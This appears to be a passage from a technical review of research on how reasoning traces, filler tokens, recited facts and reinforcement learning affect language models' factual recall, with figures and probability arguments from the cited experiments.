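The researchers converted the vectors at the filler positions into vocabulary words, using the method that Geva and colleagues had used on subjects' names. When a question asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, the first number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. With filler, the answer position also attended less to the question and more to the filler, which itself attended to the question.

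To check that the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages at death. They copied the internal values at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore held information specific to the question, and the model's answer depended on it.

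The layout of the computation is consistent with filler adding width. In the systems of equations, each value depends on the one before. Without filler, the model computed the values at the answer position, from lower layers to higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler could help even though the steps depend on each other, because four or five steps fit easily into about 60 layers. Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye on one task, so it is suggestive rather than exact.

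None of this shows that filler brings out facts a model would otherwise miss. For the one-fact questions, the researchers kept only facts the model had given correctly in at least three of four attempts when asked directly, so filler helped it use a fact it could already recall. When DeepSeek got the sum of two atomic numbers wrong despite the filler, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. In those cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them, which is the opposite of the problem in the Pennington question.

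### Whether filler only changes how the model answers

Filler could also raise accuracy for reasons other than extra computation. A long stretch of it might signal that the question is hard or that the answer should be careful. Filler also changes the words just before the answer, and Jang and colleagues showed that these words can determine whether a small model retrieves a fact.

Some fillers clearly change a model's behaviour. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B a list of animals as filler, its multiplication score fell from 90.6% to zero. The model had begun producing very long outputs instead of short answers.

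Discarding some outputs can also make filler appear more helpful than it is. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to write its own counting filler on the arithmetic task, it reasoned openly in about 60% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, and 67.4% of the remaining answers were right. When they prevented open reasoning by forcing the reply to begin with "Answer:", accuracy was 57% to 58%. The model had probably reasoned openly on the harder problems, so the remaining ones were easier. Opus 4.6 doesn't allow a forced beginning, and the same selection effect may explain much of its apparent jump from 61.7% to 91.7% on this task.

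Several controls count against the idea that filler is only a cue:

- Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then left it out. Accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as without any mention of filler. With the filler present, it was about 51% whether the prompt called it space to process the problem or a distraction.
- Baherwani and colleagues moved the filler, the word "pause" repeated, to before the question. Opus 4.5's gain on multiplication fell from 8.9 points to 1.6, and on arithmetic a gain of 6.7 points became a loss of 1.6. A cue to be careful should work in either place, but positions before the question can't process it.
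- In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the single phrase and the long filler both ended in "Let me think." The words just before the answer were the same, so they can't explain why the long filler did better.

The best evidence for a different mechanism comes from an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples. Counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question. With the block in place, the model could not have used those positions to compute the answer. The researchers suggest that the filler may instead have changed how the model spread its attention, or that the shift in the answer's position mattered.

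This result conflicts with Brauer and colleagues' transplants only if filler works the same way everywhere, and it probably doesn't. The gain that remained under the block was less than four points, in a model that benefits from filler only in some settings. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained 5.6 and 9.7 points on factual questions, and either mechanism could have produced those gains. The single-phrase control rules out an effect of thinking mode alone, but the added length could still help for reasons unrelated to the question. Researchers outside Google can't block attention inside Gemini, but they could run the same test on an open model such as Qwen3-32B. If blocking attention from the filler to the question stopped filler from helping the model recall facts, that would be direct evidence that the model uses the filler positions to search its memory.

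## Related facts as cues, and what happens when they are wrong

Filler reproduces only part of what thinking does for recall, so the content of the trace probably matters too. Yet a simple argument from probability suggests that it shouldn't. A model that thinks first samples a trace $c$ for the question $q$ and then an answer $a$. Over many runs, it gives each answer with probability

$$P_{\text{think}}(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, c)$$

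where $p(c \mid q)$ is the probability of writing that trace and $p(a \mid q, c)$ is the probability of the answer once the trace is there. This is an average over the model's own traces. If the probability of the direct answer, $p(a \mid q)$, equalled this average, thinking would not change expected accuracy. Good traces would make the right answer more likely, bad ones would make it less likely, and the two effects would cancel out.

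Suppose a model has to name the 10th king of Nepal. In 60% of its traces it lists earlier kings, and half of those traces end in the correct answer. In the other 40% it only plans a web search, and 10% of those traces end in the correct answer. Its accuracy with thinking is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. If its direct answers are right 20% of the time, thinking raises accuracy by 14 percentage points. If its direct answers are also right 34% of the time, thinking doesn't improve accuracy, even though the traces that list earlier kings are much more accurate than the others.

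The same argument applies to pass@k. Each attempt samples a new trace and then an answer, so its chance of being correct is the average over traces. If that average equalled the probability of answering correctly without a trace, pass@k would be the same with and without traces for every k. A gain at large k is therefore also a sign that the two probabilities differ.

Sampling settings complicate this a little. Suppose 5% of traces give the right answer a probability of 60% and the rest give it none, for an average of 3%. If the right answer also had a 3% probability without thinking, it could be excluded by a cutoff that keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 95%, and would never appear. With thinking, it would appear at least once in 100 attempts about 95% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues used this cutoff for Gemini-2.5-Flash in both modes, so it may account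 for some of the gain at large k. It can hardly account for the rise in single-answer accuracy from 20.6% to 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified, because it removes at most 5% of the probability at any token.

The direct answer can be a poor estimate of the average because the model produces $p(a \mid q)$ in one pass over the question, without averaging over the traces it might have written. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the average over traces and the non-thinking probability as two separate quantities.

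A mismatch between the direct estimate and the average doesn't show which is more accurate. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the probabilities needed to calculate it as an average. The questions concerned records in the prompt, not remembered facts. The mean difference between the two results was less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but other models had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash's gap was large, the calculated average was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct estimate had the smaller error. For factual recall, the gain in accuracy shows that the average over traces is usually better, but it doesn't explain why.

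### Links that training data shows only in pieces

One explanation is that the model has learned each step towards the answer better than the jump from question to answer. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. Let $A$ be the country, $B$ its capital and $C$ the climate. If the country gives no further information about the climate once the capital is known, then

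$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A)$$

A model that writes "Paris" before answering uses the two links on the right, which appeared often in its training data, instead of estimating the left side directly.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through intermediate variables helps in a simple case, a chain of variables where the training data only shows neighbours together. Their learner fits the data but is also biased towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never appear together, the data does not counter this bias, so the direct estimate treats all values as equally likely. The estimate through the intermediate variables is a mixture of the true probability and this uninformative one, so it is always closer to the truth. With two possible values and a true probability of 90%, the direct estimate is 50%. If the true probability has a weight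 of 0.8 in the mixture, the estimate through the intermediate variables is 82%.

They then trained small transformers on artificial networks of 100 variables, keeping certain pairs of related variables from ever appearing together. When each training sample contained a small neighbourhood of variables that actually influenced one another, writing out intermediate variables made the model's estimates for those pairs much more accurate. The model did about as well when it chose the intermediate variables itself as when the researchers chose the ideal ones. Writing out irrelevant variables didn't help, although filler does help some much larger models. Intermediate steps also added little when each sample contained nearly all the variables.

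The theory fits multi-hop questions better than single-hop ones. When two variables appeared together in local training samples, the model's direct estimates were almost perfect, and the parts of a stored fact normally have appeared together. The theory can explain single-hop recall only if the question's description of the fact rarely appears next to the answer, even though the fact itself is common. "The 10th King of Nepal" could be such a description, since a text can list every king in order without numbering them.

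### Asking models to write down what they know

Before models had built-in thinking modes, researchers tried prompting them to write relevant facts before answering. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method in which GPT-3 wrote up to 20 statements about each question. For a question about how many wings penguins have, a useful statement would be that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird. A second model answered the question once with each statement and once without any, and the researchers kept its most confident answer.

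Giving T5 statements that GPT-3 wrote after seeing the question raised T5's accuracy, without further training, from 39.9% to 47.3% on one set of commonsense questions and from 44.9% to 55.0% on a set of school science questions. Sentences that GPT-3 wrote without seeing the question cut the commonsense score to 21.8% and barely changed the science score, so it mattered that the statements were related to the question. But because GPT-3 wrote the statements, T5 may have received facts it had never stored, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can recall its own knowledge this way.

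Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, used recitation prompting, in which a single model recites a relevant passage from memory and then answers the question. They compare this to a student who has never read that the tenth decimal of π is 5 but can recite "3.14159 26535" and count. The recited passage resembles the text the model learned from, so producing it may be easier than answering a question about that text.

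The method raised scores on TriviaQA, but the gain came from combining 20 recitations by majority vote. The middle column below shows the average result for a single recitation, calculated from Sun and colleagues' breakdown of individual recitations.

| Model | Direct answer | One recitation | Vote over 20 recitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 48.7% | 45.7% | 53.4% |
| OPT-30B | 45.9% | 42.6% | 49.0% |

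For these two older models, the average over recitations was slightly worse than the direct answer. But UL2 gave the right answer 81% of the time when its recitation contained that answer, and 21% of the time when it didn't.

Newer models seem to do better with recitation. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recitation raised Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA score from 50.9% to 58.5%, close to the 60.1% the model reached with its own thinking mode. The prompts also included up to ten facts drawn from documents, excluding any that contained the answer, so the result doesn't reflect parametric knowledge alone.

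In recitation, the answer often appears in the recited passage, so the model only has to copy it. Factual priming is the claim that related facts make the answer easier to retrieve even when they don't state it.

### Spreading activation

The idea comes from psychology, where Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus in 1975 described human memory as a network in which thinking of one concept spreads activation to its neighbours and makes them easier to retrieve. Ma and Hewitt suggest that a model might recall Canberra more easily after thinking about Australia's major cities and about purpose-built capitals. They offer this only as loose inspiration. When they trained a model to recall facts better, its reasoning traces did not become visibly richer in associations, and it often produced the right answer sooner.

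A transformer could do something similar through attention. Geva and colleagues found that early layers add many related facts to the vector of a question's subject. If the model writes several related names, early layers might do the same for each name, and the position that produces the answer could then draw on all of these vectors. Some of this already happens when the model answers directly, so priming would have to help by giving the model more names to start from. This mechanism is a guess, because the priming experiments measured answers and not internal states.

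### Testing the facts apart from the trace

Gekhman and colleagues tested factual priming by separating the facts in Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces from everything else. The traces rarely contained step-by-step derivations. They mostly listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or described a search the model could not run. The researchers used other runs of Gemini models to turn each trace into a short list of facts:

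1. Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted every complete, self-contained factual statement. It left out plans, interpretations of the question and bare names.
2. Gemini-2.5-Flash removed statements that only repeated information from the question.
3. Gemini-2.5-Pro removed statements that gave away the answer. It did this once for the reference answer and once for the answer the model had actually given, since a wrong answer in the list could also influence the result.

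They then gave the list back to Gemini-2.5-Flash in two ways. With thinking off, they added it after the question as context, and with thinking on, they used it in place of the trace. Each version had a control with filler of about the same length, to separate the effect of the facts from that of extra computation. The filler was "There is no factual information in the context." with thinking off and "Let me think." with thinking on.

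The facts helped considerably more than the filler in both modes and on both question sets. They worked better with thinking on, where their results on EntityQuestions matched those of full thinking with much less text. The result with thinking off shows that the facts help even when the model gets them as ordinary context. The filler in that mode wasn't entirely neutral, because it included repeated statements that the context contained nothing useful. But the facts also helped more than the filler with thinking on, where the filler included no such statements.

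A more serious concern is that the list can still contain the answer. The third step removed only statements that connected the answer to the question. If a trace mentioned the right author as the winner of some prize, that statement stayed, and the model could have picked the name from the list. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer, even in a more general or more specific form. With thinking off, the remaining facts helped less than the full list but considerably more than filler, so copying a name from the list can't explain the whole effect. The stricter filter may even understate priming, because it removes the right candidate from a list but can leave the wrong ones.

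Neither filter can remove indirect clues. The facts came from complete traces, and a model may have written some of these facts after it had reached an answer. If it had already identified the author of a book, it might add the titles of her other books, which would point to her without naming her. The experiment shows that the facts in a trace help a model reach the answer, but not that the model wrote them before it found the answer, as it must have done if priming explains the original success.

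### The 10th king of Nepal

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate priming with the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Gemini-2.5-Flash answered "Jitari Malla" directly. With thinking on, it listed ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the 10th king and left the first nine. With thinking off and those nine kings as context, the model again named Birendra. With filler text of the same length instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

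Gekhman and colleagues describe the nine kings as a "semantic warm-up" for the tenth. But listing the kings in order also changes the task, because the model then only has to produce the next name. This is similar to how Sun and colleagues' student finds the tenth decimal of π, and it doesn't require activation to spread generally between related ideas.

Reciting the surrounding text can help a model recall a memorised sentence. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-large, an older model with 774 million parameters, to memorise passages and then asked it for particular sentences from them. It got 34.5% exactly right when it answered directly, mostly first sentences, and 98.5% when it recited the whole passage first. The model had stored the later sentences but could not start reciting from the middle of a passage.

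Gemini may have had the same difficulty with the kings. If it had learned them mainly as a sequence, it could recall the tenth by going through the first nine, but not directly. In that case the question isn't single-hop for this model, although it asks for a single fact. One test would be to give the model the nine kings in random order and without numbers. They should still help if they work by priming, but most of the benefit should disappear if the model relies on counting along the list.

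But counting can't explain the overall result. EntityQuestions items, such as who wrote a given book, have no sequence to follow, yet the extracted facts worked as well on them as full thinking did. The Nepal example is therefore a poor illustration of the effect, which other questions support better.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model that relies on facts it has written can be misled when those facts are wrong. To measure this risk, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash, this time with web search, check each fact separately in 100 traces per question. They dropped traces that contained no facts or had facts the checker could not confirm or refute. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong.

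| Question set | Right answers after clean traces | Right answers after traces with an error |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The labels are probably accurate. The researchers checked 20 of them by hand, ten "correct" and ten "incorrect", and agreed with all 20. But agreement on only ten "incorrect" labels is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% for that label. The researchers also instructed the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so true but obscure facts could count as errors.

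The larger problem is that hard questions can lead to both wrong facts and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whether or not the trace contains an error. If 90% of the traces for the easy question are clean but only 30% for the hard one, the pooled figures would be 63% correct after clean traces and 19% after the others. The gap would be 44 points even though the errors had no effect on the answers.

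Other signals of correctness also look much stronger when researchers pool answers to different questions than when they compare answers to the same question. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right. The classifier was good at telling questions the model knew from questions it didn't, but among answers to the same question, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%.

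Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared traces with and without errors for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces of each kind and left out those the model always got right or always got wrong. They plotted each question's accuracy after traces with errors against its accuracy after clean traces. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect. If the line passed through zero, a slope of 0.84 would mean that a question with 50% accuracy after clean traces had 42% after traces with errors. This gap is much smaller than the one in the pooled figures, so question difficulty probably explains most of the pooled gap.

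Even this smaller difference may overstate the effect of errors, because random noise in the clean-trace accuracy flattens the line. Suppose errors had no effect, each question had ten clean traces, and the questions' true accuracies were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The expected slope would be 10/12, or 0.83, almost exactly what the researchers found. With 50 clean traces per question, it would be 0.96. Many questions probably had more than ten clean traces, so noise may explain only part of the result. The average difference between the two kinds of trace on each question would be a better measure than the slope.

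Even a real difference within questions would not prove that the wrong fact caused the wrong answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of errors in reasoning models. A model that confuses Mary Engle Pennington with another inventor could give the wrong birthplace and the wrong induction year without either error causing the other. Traces with more facts also have more chances to include an error. If each fact is right 95% of the time, a trace with two facts has a 10% chance of at least one error and a trace with ten has a 40% chance. A model may write more facts when it has trouble finding the answer.

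To establish cause, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* and found that instructions inserted into the trace strongly changed models' answers, though the questions asked for opinions, such as who the five greatest scientists are. Zhu and colleagues' experiment is closer to factual recall. When the model had the title of the right passage, reciting the passage before answering raised accuracy on questions about it from 26.7% to 59.7%. When the title belonged to a random passage, reciting lowered accuracy from 20.7% to 16.0%. The drop was small, but it also occurred with two other kinds of label.

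Individual errors don't always matter, though. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), corrupting what a trace stated about parts of a molecule had almost no effect on the probability of the answer, but replacing the whole trace changed about 30% of the previously correct answers. In that task, the model could still read information about the molecule in the prompt. A model recalling a fact has no comparable source, so it may depend more on what it has written. Replacing one true fact in a recall trace with a false one, while leaving the rest unchanged, would test this directly.

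### Choosing traces with correct facts

Wrong facts in a trace can warn of a wrong answer even if they don't cause it. Gekhman and colleagues estimated how accurate Gemini-2.5-Flash would be if it used only certain kinds of trace. For each question, they calculated the share of right answers among all 100 traces, among those that stated facts, and among those whose facts were all correct. They left out the few questions for which any of these groups was empty.

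| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

In the averaging formula, this leaves $p(a \mid q, c)$ unchanged and gives more weight to better traces. Each question counts equally in every row, so hard questions can't create the gains, although they do inflate the pooled figures.

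Errors also appear to make only a modest difference in the table. Requiring the facts to be correct added 1.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions, compared with all traces that stated facts. If half of those traces contained an error, the gap between clean and flawed traces for the same question would be about two to three points; if only a fifth did, it would be about six or seven. Both estimates are far below the pooled gaps of 15 and 39 points. On SimpleQA Verified, whether a trace stated facts made more difference than whether they were all correct.

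Part of the gain from correct facts may come from checking the answer indirectly. If a trace leaves out a king and calls Birendra the ninth, a search that finds this mistake also shows why the tenth king is wrong. A system that can check every fact in a trace by web search could usually just look up the answer. Gekhman and colleagues see more promise in training, where rewarding correct intermediate facts could teach the model to write better traces without needing a search each time it answers.

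## Searching through memory, and how training teaches it

A model can also use a trace to search its memory by writing down a possible answer, checking it against what it knows, and trying another if it doesn't fit. Gemini-2.5-Flash often listed candidate answers in its traces, but Gekhman and colleagues left bare names out of the facts they extracted to test factual priming, so their experiment provides little evidence about search. Priming makes the right answer more likely to come up, but a search also requires the model to recognise that answer once it has written it.

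### Proposing answers and recognising the right one

Reverse questions show how a search can work. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on descriptions of people invented by Berglund and colleagues, then asked it to name people from their descriptions. For the people in the test, the training text had always given the name before the description.

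The answer to one question was a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. In its trace, the model recalled Cassidy Hammond, who designed a floating city, then Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, then Maxwell Alderwood, a mystery writer. It rejected them and more than a dozen others before it found the diver. Each time, it went from a name to a description, which was the direction it had learned, so it never had to reverse a fact. Multiple-choice options help with reverse questions in much the same way, but here the model generated the options itself.

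Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini this method by fine-tuning it on a few example traces, then rewarding it for correct answers. Another model, which had the right answers, wrote the traces. A copy of Gemini that had learned only the facts failed even with 16 attempts per question. The copy that could think before answering named some of the people, and more attempts helped, but its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low. It did much worse than a model that had all the facts in its prompt.

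One difficulty is that the model has to think of the right name. Chaudhry and colleagues made this easier by also training Gemini to produce random names from the set of 120. The model must then judge each name correctly, and small errors of judgement add up over a long list. Suppose a model goes through $m$ candidates in random order, one of them right, and stops at the first one it accepts. If it accepts the right candidate with probability $r$ and each wrong one with probability $f$, its chance of success is

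$$P = r \cdot \frac{1-(1-f)^m}{m f}$$

With $r$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, the model succeeds 58% of the time with 20 candidates but only 15% of the time with 120. Lowering $f$ to 1% raises the success rate with 120 candidates to 53%. Searching a long list therefore requires very reliable recognition.

Davidson and colleagues give some reason to think that recognising a fact is easier than producing it. Their models could recognise invented facts before they could produce them, and the ability to recognise them also lasted longer. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and levelled off higher. The facts a search could recover are those a model can recognise but cannot produce directly.

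But a model that can recognise an answer may still fail to find it by searching. Davidson and colleagues found a gap between recognition and production even though they had told their models to reason before answering. A model is unlikely to propose "Hoibalbali", the invented cure for an invented disease, unless something prompts it to. Models can also recognise too many answers as correct. After training on a changed answer, the models produced only the new one but still confirmed the old one as correct too. A model searching for a city's current mayor could therefore stop at a former one.

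### Walking through a classification

When facts belong to an organised system, a model can narrow the search in steps instead of testing answers one by one. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, call this hierarchical traversal. Their main example is code 57.95 in ICD-9-CM, a classification of diagnoses and medical procedures. Asked to choose the code's meaning from four options, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, wrongly picked a procedure for relieving pressure in the eye.

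DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to think, worked down through the coding system. It recalled that chapter 11 covers the urinary system, with codes 55 to 59, that 57 covers the bladder, and that 57.9 covers other operations on the bladder. It then correctly identified 57.95 as the replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter. V3 also answered correctly when prompted to recall the structure of the code before choosing.

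V3 could have picked the catheter using only the fact that 57 means the bladder, because the wrong options concerned the eye, a joint and the heart. Its correct answer therefore doesn't show that it had stored the meaning of 57.95.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, each with a chat version (which they call "instruct") and a reasoning version, on three sets of questions:

- MedConceptsQA asks for the meaning of medical codes.
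- IPC-Lookup has 94 questions about patent codes, with wrong options drawn from neighbouring codes.
- PopQA asks open questions about single facts, such as a capital or a composer.

They used three prompts: one for the bare answer, one for an answer followed by an explanation, and one, the structured prompt, for recalled information followed by an answer. The table gives accuracy for DeepSeek-V3 and R1, based on a majority vote over three runs.

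| Question set | Bare answer, V3 / R1 | Answer, then explanation, V3 / R1 | Recall, then answer, V3 / R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedConceptsQA | 54.1% / 77.8% | 63.2% / 79.0% | 71.7% / 79.2% |
| IPC-Lookup | 41.5% / 63.8% | 59.6% / 67.0% | 55.3% / 57.4% |
| PopQA | 43.0% / 51.3% | 50.5% / 55.7% | 56.9% / 56.9% |

On medical codes, the structured prompt cut the gap between V3 and R1 from 23.7 points to 7.5, so V3 must have held much of the information it needed. On patent codes, the gap shrank partly because R1 got six more questions wrong with the structured prompt than with the bare one.

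It is less clear that the hierarchy itself made the difference. The second prompt put the explanation after the answer, too late to help, so only the structured prompt reliably made the chat models write something before answering. Free reasoning of the same length might have helped as much. The second prompt also raised V3's score on medical codes by nine points, which suggests the prompt's wording mattered too.

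The PopQA results support the same conclusion. The structured prompt for these questions asked the model to identify the type of fact, recall what was relevant and then answer, without mentioning a hierarchy. With this prompt, V3 caught up with R1 completely. In one case, the chat version of Kimi-K2.5 gave two different wrong capitals for Poni Province with the other prompts. With the structured prompt, it wrote that Poni is a province of Burkina Faso in West Africa and then correctly named Gaoua. Working down a hierarchy may be just one useful way to recall related facts before answering.

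The structured prompt also made answers more reliable. On medical codes, Kimi-K2.5's chat version got 78% of questions right in all three runs, up from 60%, and the share it got wrong in all three fell from 29% to 6%. More varied guessing could not have produced both changes.

To test longer paths, Zhang and colleagues gave V3 and R1 two patent codes and asked for the nearest category that contains both. They scored the path each model wrote from 0 to 1. V3 scored higher on two-step paths (0.865 against 0.725), but R1 scored higher from four steps on, with a lead of 0.107 at six. Each length had only 20 questions, although a larger test with categories from an online encyclopedia database showed a similar pattern. Because these questions require several facts, the results are better evidence about multi-hop recall than about single-hop recall.

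### Teaching a model to recall

R1's lead over V3 may not come from reinforcement learning alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers may combine several kinds of training, so comparing released models can't isolate the effect of any one. They therefore trained a chat model, Qwen3-8B-Instruct, themselves.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues used a common version called GRPO, which gives each answer $i$ in a group an advantage

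$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If every answer in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

The training set had 731 PopQA questions whose subject and answer never appeared close together in a large public text collection. The test set had 208 questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times, so Qwen had probably seen those facts before. Qwen had missed every question in both sets three times. The two sets covered different relations. For example, the training questions asked about directors, authors and genres, while the test questions asked about composers, parents and capitals.

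Qwen answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly after reinforcement learning, but only 0.96% after supervised training on the correct answers to the same training questions. For a larger Qwen model, the figures were 7.05% and 0.64%. The training questions didn't contain the test facts, so the gain must have come from better use of what the model had already learned.

The rise from 0% to 10.1% is 21 questions out of 208, and the starting score was zero only because the researchers had selected questions the model missed. If Qwen gets a question right 10% of the time, it has a 73% chance of missing it three times in a row, so a few right answers would appear even without training. Supervised training produced two right answers, which suggests that this effect was small. But supervised training can also harm recall, so having an untrained model answer a fourth time would have been a better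 comparison.

Supervised training on the model's own right answers, collected once at the start, reached only 2.4%. Collecting new right answers as the model improved raised this to 9.6%, almost as high as GRPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learns to reach its knowledge by repeatedly trying and keeping what works. But the experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model learned to walk through a hierarchy.

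Copying a better model's traces seems to teach less. Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers from a Qwen model that had learned from R1's traces. In 80% of them, the model used phrases such as "Wait" but never really gave up its first guess. It had learned the wording of a search without learning to reject wrong candidates, which a search requires.

Ma and Hewitt used a similar method on GPT-OSS-20B, rewarding correct answers to TriviaQA questions and leaving the model free to write any trace. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while fine-tuning on 40,000 of the model's own successful traces raised it to only 63.8%. The gain partly carried over to Natural Questions, where accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%, but accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed, from 3.5% to 4.1%.

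The traces looked no better to a reader, and averaged 107 tokens instead of 94. When Ma and Hewitt asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model's trace led it to an invented Pakistani writer named Abdul Hamid. The trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." The trained model did search when asked in which country the Manuel M. Torres dam is the largest hydroelectric plant. It considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, then recalled the dam's full name and its river and correctly settled on Mexico.

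The Kipling trace is hard to explain as a search. The trained model had apparently become more likely to produce the name immediately, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a trace.

### Better recall without thinking

*Beyond Reasoning* answers this by training three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give a short answer immediately, without thinking first, and rewarding only correct answers. The researchers removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on average across TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions.

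The average relative gain was about 27%, or 36% without SimpleQA, where training made no real difference and the models stayed at around 4%. The trained models also beat untrained models that used chain-of-thought prompting or a vote over 32 answers.

Part of the measured gain may come from clearer answers rather than better recall. A language model graded all the answers, and the researchers checked 100 of its grades from before training and 100 from after. It had wrongly rejected 11 correct answers in the first sample and 5 in the second. Accuracy in these samples rose from 45% to 59% by the model's grades, but only from 56% to 64% by the human grades. The samples are too small for a reliable correction, but the true improvement in recall is probably somewhat smaller than reported.

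The untrained model could already produce most of the facts that training recovered, if it was sampled repeatedly. Training mostly turned unlikely correct answers into the most likely ones. On Natural Questions, a trained model's first one or two answers did about as well as 16 or 32 answers from the untrained model. By 256 answers, the gap between the two models had nearly closed.

Training also helped the model recall some facts that had seemed to be missing. The researchers took questions the untrained model got wrong and sampled 128 answers to each. The trained model correctly answered about 52% of the questions for which 9 to 16 of the samples were right. It still answered 6% to 13% of the questions for which none were right.

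These results complicate the idea that a model can't recall some facts without thinking. Gekhman and colleagues call an answer "effectively unreachable" when a model doesn't produce it in 100 direct attempts. But if each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 0.5%, that chance is 61% for 100 attempts and 28% for 256. A run of 128 wrong answers is compatible with a $p$ as high as 2.3%. Whether a fact counts as unreachable therefore depends on how many answers the researchers sample.

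It also depends on how they sample. The models in *Beyond Reasoning* could draw any token, while Gekhman and colleagues used a cutoff that excluded the least probable ones.

If training on direct answers can recover such facts, thinking is not necessary to reach them. The trace may make up for a model's lack of practice at answering directly. But nobody has yet shown that direct training can replace thinking for the hardest facts. Direct training failed on SimpleQA, where thinking helped much larger models, but the small models trained this way may have lacked many of those facts altogether. A fair test would be to train two copies of a large hybrid model on the same questions, one with thinking and one without, and compare them on new facts.

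Chaudhry and colleagues came close to this with questions that require more than recall. They study latent generalisation, the ability to use facts that training text implies but never states. For example, a model that has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded should be able to say that dogs are warm-blooded. Using invented categories, the researchers trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one with thinking and one without. The copy with thinking was much better at combining facts, and it also did better on a second set of invented facts that neither copy had practised on during reinforcement learning. Pure reversals remained hard for both copies.

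So thinking seems most useful when the model has to combine stored facts or recall one in the reverse of the order it learned. When the model could state a fact in the order it learned it, training it to answer directly may provide much of the same benefit.

The two training studies differ on one point. In *Beyond Reasoning*, repeatedly training a model on its own right answers worked less well than reinforcement learning, which also makes wrong answers less likely. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference between these methods, but with 208 test questions they could have missed a gap of nearly five points. Both studies found that the model learned more from new answers it generated itself than from a fixed set of correct ones.

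### False statements that training reinforces

When the reward depends only on the final answer, training also reinforces whatever the model wrote before it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its trace that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and gives the right final answer, "Mount Everest". Because the answer is right, training makes the whole trace more likely, including the statement about Arizona.

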